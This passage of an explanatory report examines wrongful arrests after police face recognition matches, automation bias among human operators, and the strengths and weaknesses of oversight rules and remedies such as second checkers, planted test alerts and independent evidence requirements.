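| Alvi Choudhury | Retrospective | Work meetings and visible differences | Almost 10 hours |
| Robert Dillon | Retrospective | Proof that he was at work | More than 2 months |
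| Angela Lipps | Retrospective | Bank records | More than 5 months |
| Kimberlee Williams | Retrospective | Social media posts | About 6 months |

The officers who stopped Thompson needed to know whether he was a particular man on a list, which a passport could settle. The police already knew who Lipps was, so a passport could not have cleared her. They needed evidence of where she had been to determine whether she was the unknown woman in the bank. A correct identity check can therefore leave a false match from a retrospective search undetected.

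Even when a false match leads to a lawsuit, years may pass before the analyst is questioned about the error. A trained image examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams from hundreds of candidates as the man who had stolen watches from a shop. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that in 2023, when lawyers questioned the examiner under oath, she said she had "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips. She had compared the features closely and still chosen the wrong man, so careful examination does not guarantee that an analyst will rule out a lookalike.

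A state police spokeswoman said that Michigan relies on investigators to corroborate such leads. The investigators may assume that a trained examiner has already established a match, so the state police and the investigators can each leave the checking to the other.

### How a witness can seem to confirm a match

Detectives often show a witness a suspect's photograph alongside photographs of other people. The witness's choice may not be independent evidence, because facial recognition software searches for people who resemble the offender, and an innocent person it selects may also look right to the witness. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told The Washington Post that the resemblance can be too close for many people to tell the difference.

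A witness's identification is weaker evidence of guilt when an innocent suspect would closely resemble the culprit. In a hypothetical case, a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the witness looks, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. Being picked raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 86% if witnesses pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, but only to 55% if they pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time.

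Police can also influence a witness. After an attack on a security guard near St. Louis, a detective ran a blurred image of a man wearing a hood and a surgical mask through face recognition software, which returned several candidates, including Christopher Gatlin. Eight months after the attack, officers showed six photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. He put Gatlin's picture in the discard pile and pointed to another man, then became unsure. A detective encouraged him to imagine the men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin.

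That choice was the only evidence police had when they filed the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, some of it because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. The charges lasted more than two and a half years, until a judge excluded the identification after seeing a video of it. The lead detective admitted in court that the steps he had taken were not a reliable way to identify someone.

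Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a false match led to a tainted witness identification. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) argues that follow-up steps can make an unreliable match worse. This is true of steps that rely on the same facial resemblance as the match, but bank records, fingerprints or a phone's location could expose the mistake.

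### What the Washington Post found

A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 identified eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after using face recognition. Police could probably have cleared most of them before the arrest with basic checks, such as confirming an alibi, comparing tattoos or following up DNA evidence.

To look beyond the known errors, the newspaper identified 75 police departments that used the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Only 23 had records detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated the matches. Of these, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, mostly in breach of their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

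Skipping these checks does not always lead police to the wrong person. In Florence, Kentucky, the newspaper found four arrests made without independent corroboration. One of those people pleaded guilty, and the other three cases were still pending. An officer who skips the checks and gets a guilty plea has little reason to start doing them. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against a Florence detective over another arrest.

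The known cases cannot show how common such errors are. By June 2026, Common Dreams had counted at least 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States, but nobody knows how many searches or arrests to compare this with. Most states do not explicitly require police to disclose their use of face recognition. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* describes reports that obscured its use with phrases such as "by utilization of investigative databases". Someone who pleads guilty without learning of the search may never be counted.

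Detroit police ran 100 facial recognition searches in 2023, one of which led to the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff. She was eight months pregnant, and police held her for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking. These figures don't give an error rate, because other mistakes may be unknown and many searches produce no arrest.

### Automation bias or poor investigation

The clearest example of automation bias comes from Reno, Nevada. In September 2023, a casino's face recognition system matched a customer, Jason Killinger, with a man the casino had banned for sleeping there. Killinger carried several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. The police officer called to the casino suspected that someone at the Department of Motor Vehicles had helped Killinger get false papers, and arrested him.

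The officer had evidence against the match but invented a theory to explain it away. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* adds that, by his own account, he had made as many as hundreds of arrests after such matches. City lawyers' filings suggest that police considered the casino's system so reliable that they asked for its help in identifying suspects. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing the effect of a long run of apparently successful matches.

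But the officer also testified that his department normally accepted matches from reputable businesses, and his sergeant told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could settle the man's identity. He may have been following custom and orders as much as his own experience. The earlier arrests also do not prove that the earlier matches were correct. He has since said that he would not make the same decision again, but he said so after training and a lawsuit, so the visible error may not be the only reason he changed his mind.

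Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks for a robbery in 2019. The Washington Post says DNA and fingerprints from the scene clearly pointed to someone else, but Yu and Wessler say police did not wait for the test results. The case fits automation bias if police had the results and ignored them, but haste is a simpler explanation if they acted before the results arrived.

Jason Vernau's case, one of the Post's eight, is harder to blame on deference to a false match. Miami police ran face recognition on a man in a bank's security video, and the software correctly identified him as Vernau. But the bank had sent police the wrong clip, and Vernau was an ordinary customer. According to his lawyer, police never checked the time of the transaction or Vernau's accounts.

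Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that police, not software, were usually at fault in the Post's cases. In Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), Fargo's police chief similarly blamed overlooked steps and a training problem for the Lipps case. Police also made such mistakes long before face recognition. Since 1989, 986 US exonerations, more than a quarter of the total, have involved mistaken witnesses.

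Trust in the software and poor investigation can both contribute to a wrongful arrest, since a detective who believes the software has solved the case has less reason to keep investigating. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know how the same detectives treat an equally weak lead from another source, such as an anonymous tip. If the detectives skip the same checks there, the problem is poor investigation in general. The case reports do not include that comparison. They also rely partly on motives that people described or lawyers inferred years later, when everyone knew the match was wrong.

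### What police forces did after their errors

The Detroit police are the best-known example of a force that used face recognition less after its mistakes became public. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives the figures.

| Year | Searches by Detroit police |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

Detroit's facial recognition searches peaked in 2021, after false matches had led police to wrongly arrest Michael Oliver in 2019 and Robert Williams in 2020. Searches fell most steeply in 2024, the year after Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest and the year the city settled with Williams. Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would need independent evidence before seeking a warrant for someone the software had identified. A match followed by a witness picking the person from a set of photographs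 is no longer enough to seek one.

The new rule makes a search less useful to a detective, who must now find other evidence even if the match is correct. Lawsuits also make a mistake more expensive. For both reasons, police might search less even if their estimate of the software's accuracy stayed the same. A member of the city's police oversight board was making a judgement about policy when she said she wanted the technology kept for "the last resort".

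The totals also don't show how analysts treated the results. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, but poor images or suspects missing from the database could explain that as easily as sceptical analysts could. To measure trust, researchers would need to know how often analysts accepted comparable candidates before and after the errors.

Fargo's police chief banned the use of other departments' face recognition systems in response to the Lipps case. But as soon as he discovered the mistake, he sent the security camera images to the state's system, which produced new possible suspects. He distrusted only one supplier, an example of what Lee and See call specificity. The department's new policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, requires a supervisor to review the evidence before a case goes to a prosecutor.

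In London, use of the system grew after the Thompson stop. The force began a policy review within three weeks and raised its alert threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 that July, although the judgment does not attribute either step to his case. Between January and 10 September 2024, 2.1% of alerts were false. At that rate, nine or ten of the next 453 alerts would have been false, but none was.

The force paid Thompson a settlement and later announced that it would double its deployments, according to the BBC's *Facial recognition tech mistook me for wanted man*. Deployments rose from about 17 a month in the year to September 2025 to 30 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Senior officers decide when and where to deploy the system, so this growth is a poor measure of how much the operators in the vans trust it, as Detroit's decline is for its analysts.

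## Human oversight rules tested against the evidence

As police scan more faces, more people depend on operators to catch false matches. Laws and police policies specify who must check an alert, and sometimes how many people must do so, but rarely how good they must be at comparing faces.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act classes remote biometric identification, including live and retrospective face recognition, as high-risk. Its oversight rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret and override its output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This last requirement is based on the assumption that someone who knows about the bias can resist it.

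Nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The assumption is that two people will let fewer errors through than one. But the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Governments could therefore drop the second check in the work most likely to lead to a stop or an arrest. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable" in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*.

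According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. Police may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a retrospective match.

The rules for this group of high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the original date as 2 August 2026. Some systems that public authorities use have until 2 August 2030, according to *AI Act update*, a summary by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

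In England and Wales, the College of Policing calls the human check "adjudication". The engagement officer on the street assesses the alert, with help from the operator if needed, and considers whether glare, a head covering or the algorithm itself could have affected the result. This assumes that officers can recognise when these factors have misled the software. The definition does not require the officer and the operator to judge the faces separately. The College's *Live facial recognition* does not cover retrospective searches or phone apps.

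The Metropolitan Police policy, which Holgate and Farbey quote in their judgment, says that an alert must not automatically lead to an approach. But officers are generally expected to approach the person once they have reviewed the alert and assessed the risk. An alert alone is not enough to justify an arrest, a search or a detention, and police in Western Australia have a similar rule on arrests. Under such rules, talking to the person is meant to be an easy way to correct mistakes, which works only if officers are ready to change their minds. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment*, Shaun Thompson says that his bank cards and passport did not convince the officers who stopped him. The judgment says that a picture of his passport did confirm his identity.

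Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, lost their challenge to the London policy in April 2026, and Thompson said he would appeal. The court had to decide whether the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where and why to use the cameras and whom to look for. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. The judges also treated evidence about how officers applied the policy on the street as irrelevant to the legal question. The ruling therefore establishes that the policy is clear enough to be lawful, but not that operators can catch false matches. Page (2026) also notes, in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

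The UK government is planning a new law. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) invited comments until 12 February 2026, and the government responded on 4 November. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* describes an independent body with the power to pause deployments, a new code of practice, and a duty on police to show through independent tests of the software that it is not biased. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that the commissioner, William Webster, has asked what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice. Big Brother Watch objects in its *Comments on the Government's response to facial recognition public consultation* that police would face little legal accountability for breaching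 a code.

### Judging the faces before seeing the answer

An operator who sees the system's answer first may anchor on it and adjust too little. Comparing the faces before seeing the answer might prevent this. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested the idea in three online experiments with people living in Germany, reported in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026). The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs, and the best tenth of participants earned a bonus.

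In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer beside half of the pairs and could request it for the rest, which they did about 27% of the time. They were more likely to follow an answer they had requested than one that appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could sometimes request a similarity score. They seem to have requested it when they doubted the answer, and they did worse on those pairs.

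The third experiment had 86 participants. For one set of 40 pairs, the AI's answer appeared with the faces. For another, participants answered first. They saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their own. The table converts the published percentages into errors per 1,000 pairs. The AI alone would have made 75 errors.

| Type of error | Answer shown with the faces | Answer shown only after a disagreement |
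|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, participant ended up agreeing | 21 | 28 |
| AI right, participant ended up disagreeing | 56 | 40 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

When participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, their error rate was slightly lower than the AI's, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better than when they saw its answer at once. Kokje and colleagues point out that participants who answered first accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, nine per 1,000 pairs instead of 21. But on another 19 pairs, they had already made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer, so no disagreement prompted them to look again.

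On the pairs that the AI got wrong, about 26% of participants' first answers were also wrong. After they saw the AI's answer, that rose to 38%, because about one in six of those who had been right switched to the AI's answer. When the AI's answer appeared with the faces, only 28% of answers were wrong. Each condition had just 258 answers, and people who expect a second chance may take less care over their first answer. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that judging first would stop operators from accepting false matches.

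The method is also hard to use in a police van. A pair of faces appears on the operator's screen only when the system finds a match, so the operator knows the system's answer before looking. To hide it, the police would have to mix in pairs that scored below the threshold, and checking those would take time while the person walked away. The method would be easier for an analyst at a desk, because the software could shuffle the candidates and hide their scores until the analyst had rated each face.

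### Combining separate judgements

An agency could average separate ratings from a person and the system instead of letting the person approve or overrule the system. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, did this with existing results from 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners and 32 students. Each person had rated 84 pairs from 1 (sure they are the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people), without seeing an algorithm's answer. The researchers converted an algorithm's scores to the same scale.

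If the algorithm's score converts to 1.4 and a person gives the pair a 4, the average is 2.7, which is on the "same person" side of the midpoint. If the person is certain and gives it a 5, the average is 3.2, which is on the "different people" side. In this example, the person can therefore outweigh the algorithm only when certain.

The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a pair showing the same person is rated more likely to match than a pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

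| Who makes the decision | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 |
| Each person combined with the algorithm | 0.962 |
| Suitable people combined with the algorithm, algorithm alone for the rest | 0.969 |
| People in the best possible pairs | 0.973 |
| People in random pairs | 0.946 |

Combining a person's judgments with the algorithm's helped most when the two were about equally accurate. A person whose accuracy was up to 0.092 below the algorithm's could still improve the result, because the two made different mistakes. People further below it mostly made the result worse. Across all participants, about a quarter of the pairings did worse than the algorithm alone, and the worst scored 0.874.

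A second test with 184 people showed the same pattern, but the limit was 0.188, so an agency would have to measure its own limit. The researchers chose each limit using the same people on whom they measured the benefit, which probably makes selection look somewhat better than it would with new staff.

Today's police systems leave less room for improvement. An algorithm that scores 0.999 can gain at most 0.001, and few people are likely to be accurate enough to improve it. These averages also cover all kinds of pairs, while van operators see only pairs that have passed a strict threshold. A good overall score may therefore hide poor judgement on lookalikes.

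The method also conflicts with Article 14, which requires that people be able to override the system. Averaging can produce a match even when the person says the faces don't match. Phillips and colleagues would use the algorithm's decision alone when a person is too inaccurate to help, which would leave no human check on those matches.

### A second checker

Requiring a second person to confirm each match can remove most false alerts, but only if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each operator accepts 15% of false alerts, as in the earlier examples, and officers act only if both accept.

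| How the second operator decides | False alerts that both accept |
|---|---|
| Independently, with all false alerts equally difficult | 2% |
| Independently, but one in five shows a close lookalike | 7% |
| Copies the first operator half the time | 9% |
| Always copies the first operator | 15% |

The second row assumes that 60% of operators accept a close lookalike and fewer than 4% accept any other false alert. Two operators who never speak to each other will then still make many of the same errors, because both accept the same lookalikes. Stricter thresholds leave a larger share of close lookalikes among the false alerts, so a second checker will remove a smaller share of the errors.

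The EU rule requires the two people to verify the match "separately", but Article 14 does not specify whether the second may know the first's decision. The Act's introductory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of them to be the person operating the system. British practice shows how this can weaken the check. At ports, each later reviewer knows that a colleague has seen a match, and in the South Wales vans, civilian staff often left the decision to police officers.

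A check would be more independent if the second person judged the pair without seeing the first one's answer, and both recorded their answers before they could talk. Both would still know that the system had issued an alert. With the operators in the example, the rule would also let almost a fifth of correctly matched people go, and police would lose others in the crowd while waiting for a second answer. Police can accept that delay more easily in a retrospective search, where they aren't trying to stop someone who is walking past.

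### Choosing skilled people and training them

Agencies could give operators a face-matching test and select those who do well. Phillips and colleagues note that professional examiners and super-recognisers (people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces) do better than novices, but that scores vary widely within every group and some novices beat experts. A job title or long service is therefore a poor substitute for a test. The EU's requirement of "necessary competence" could include a minimum score, but neither article sets one.

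Good scores on an ordinary test may not carry over to police work, where false alerts are so rare that even a skilled operator is likely to become biased towards accepting matches. Forces would need to use tests that include lookalikes only rarely, and retest operators after they have spent months in the job.

Training has a weaker record of improving the comparison itself. Kokje and colleagues cite the study of Sydney passport officers as evidence that neither regular practice nor training makes people better at it. According to reviews of automation research, warnings about automation bias do not reliably prevent it either, although the students in Fysh and Bindemann's study followed the labels less when told to ignore them. That instruction makes sense when 20% of the labels are wrong, but operators who followed it on a system that is nearly always right would lose good information.

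Article 14 requires that operators be able to interpret the system's output correctly, and explaining how the system reached its answer might help them judge it. Kokje and colleagues review studies of explanations from several fields. Some found that explanations improved decisions, others found no effect, and a few found that people followed wrong advice more often, since simply seeing an explanation can increase trust. In one face study they cite, people did better when they saw the AI's decision, but not when they saw a map of the facial regions behind it.

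Training is more promising for teaching people the rules than for helping them tell similar faces apart. A short course can correct the belief, common in the Home Office survey, that a match is legally sufficient evidence of identification.

### Planting false alerts

Airport security uses software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the threat was a test. A police force could do the same with false alerts, using recorded footage of volunteers who resemble people on the watchlist. It would end each test before an officer approached anyone.

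Such tests would make false alerts more common. London's operators get about ten alerts per deployment, so planting one false alert each time would raise the share of alerts that are false from about 0.5% to roughly 9%. Under the earlier formula for the best response bias, an operator who has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad should accept about 95% of false alerts at the lower share but only 56% at the higher one. She would also wrongly reject between 1% and 2% of correct alerts at the higher share, compared with almost none at the lower one.

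Real operators may not respond this way, since short periods with many mismatches did not solve the problem in earlier face-matching experiments. Operators may also learn to recognise the tests, for example when they cannot find the person in the crowd.

The case for using planted alerts to measure operators' performance is stronger. A team that deploys once a week and gets one planted false alert each time would see 40 in about ten months, roughly the number needed to tell a careful team from a careless one. The tests would also have to include correct alerts, or a team could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Forces could get these from the staff who already walk past the cameras to test the software, and who are listed on what the College of Policing calls a "Blue Watchlist". If the operators did not know who was on that list, the walks would also show how often they dismiss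 a correct alert.

Planting false alerts in real deployments carries risks. An operator busy with a test may miss a wanted person, and one who has just failed several tests may become too suspicious of later alerts. Forces could run some of the tests on quiet days or on recorded deployments, though operators who know they are watching a recording may behave differently.

### Reporting how decisions turned out

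Operators can discover false alerts from reports on street encounters, but when most of a system's alerts are correct, they mostly learn to expect a match. The reports also leave out wanted people whom operators let go.

A force could fill that gap by having skilled examiners review a sample of dismissed alerts, mixed with accepted ones so that the examiners did not know what the operator had decided. The examiners could not establish who each person was, but they could identify likely mistakes. Their reviews would also provide some of the missing records of rejected alerts. The objection is that keeping images of people the operator had judged not to be on the watchlist would intrude on their privacy. The EU rules require organisations to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs might not include the operator's reasons or the result of a stop.

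Reports of errors would be more useful if they included the two faces and described which features revealed the mistake. An operator told only that an alert was false learns little except that the system is sometimes wrong. Seeing the images again might show that the person on the watchlist had a mole or a different ear shape. No study of match system operators has tested whether such reports improve later decisions.

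### Evidence that does not depend on the face

Police can also require evidence unrelated to resemblance, such as bank records or a phone's location, before they arrest anyone. This limits the harm when operators misjudge a match, because a lookalike is unlikely to have been near the crime by chance, but it does not make operators better at comparing faces. The Detroit settlement contains such a rule, and the wrongful arrests of Kimberlee Williams, Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon suggest how much it could prevent.

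The EU Act prohibits a harmful legal decision based "solely" on a retrospective match, so the rule's strength depends on what counts as a further basis. If an officer's own view that the faces look alike counts, police can satisfy the rule with the same resemblance that caused the false match. Detroit's rule closes a similar gap for witness identifications.

The Washington Post's investigation found that police do not always follow human oversight rules. The rules are harder to skip when a supervisor or judge asks for the evidence before approving a warrant.

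In live use, officers usually have to stop a person to get evidence of identity, so the rule can prevent a wrongful arrest but not the wrongful stop before it. The rule may even make operators less careful, because they can expect the officer on the street to catch any mistake.

### How more trust and less trust can both do harm

Some of these remedies mainly change how willing an operator is to accept a match. On a very precise system, a change in either direction leads the operator either to accept more false matches or to reject more true ones. The table shows what four imaginary operators would do with 1,000 alerts, of which five are false, about the same share of false alerts as in London.

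| Operator | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) | False alerts caught, out of 5 | Correct alerts rejected, out of 995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 2 | 0 | 4.2 | 158 |
| Trusting | 2 | −1 | 2.5 | 23 |
| Very trusting | 2 | −2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Trusting and more skilled | 3 | −1 | 3.5 | 6 |

The first three operators see the faces equally well. As an operator's trust grows, she rejects fewer wanted people but also catches fewer false alerts, until her check has almost no effect. If a false alert then leads to a wrongful stop and she becomes doubtful again, she will catch most of the next false alerts but will also let about one in six correctly matched people walk past. Colleagues who see those missed arrests may press her to accept more alerts.

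The fourth operator does better than the second on both counts. Better images or more time to look could have the same effect as greater skill. A warning to "be careful" may only move an operator up the first three rows, and praise for making many arrests may move her down.

How much an operator should trust alerts depends on how police weigh accepting a false alert against rejecting a correct one. An operator who moves from "very trusting" to "trusting" catches about 1.7 more false alerts but also rejects about 21 more correct ones. The change is worthwhile only if a wrong stop does at least 12 or 13 times as much harm as a correct stop does good. That comparison depends on the kind of stop, so a single instruction is unlikely to suit both a missed court appointment and a murder warrant.

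### Should the human check stay as it is?

Police forces defend the present system by pointing to its record. Holgate and Farbey report that the Metropolitan Police had 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person. The force's policy requires training for operators and engagement officers. If the software makes so few mistakes, very few people can be wrongly stopped even when the human check is imperfect.

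That record is better evidence about the software than about the operators, since officers still engaged with people after the other eight false alerts. It also covers only live use, while retrospective searches depend far more on the analyst's judgement.

Some researchers object to the human check. Phillips and colleagues write that it can lower the accuracy of face recognition, because people override correct answers even when they know that they are less accurate than the machine. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, most of the remaining errors were of this kind. But accuracy in these tests weights missed and false matches equally. A force that considers a wrongful stop much worse than a missed suspect could reasonably accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer false matches. Operators also notice things that the comparison does not cover, such as a warrant that a court has already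 dealt with.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then make faulty systems seem legitimate and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

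Green's first point fits retrospective searches well. In several of the American cases, analysts and detectives compared the faces and approved a wrong match, which gave it more authority than the software's result alone. The point fits live use in London less well, because the system there would produce few errors even without a human check. His point about responsibility applies to both uses. After a wrongful stop, the force can say that an officer made the final decision, and the officer can say that policy generally expected officers to approach people the system flagged.

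Green's proposal requires police to find out whether the human check works before they rely on it, but does not require them to remove it. Defenders of human checks can argue that removal would leave the person who is stopped even worse off. Without the operators, all 12 false alerts in London could have led to a stop, and nobody could have asked whether a 14-year-old in school uniform was plausibly the man on the list.

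*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a force has two trained people and an override button, but a team that approves every alert would still pass. An experiment with planted alerts would expose that team, though the force would need to repeat it whenever a new algorithm or threshold changed the kind of false alert that operators see. Under the UK plans, police will have to provide independent tests of the software, and the new watchdog could ask for tests of the operators at the same time.
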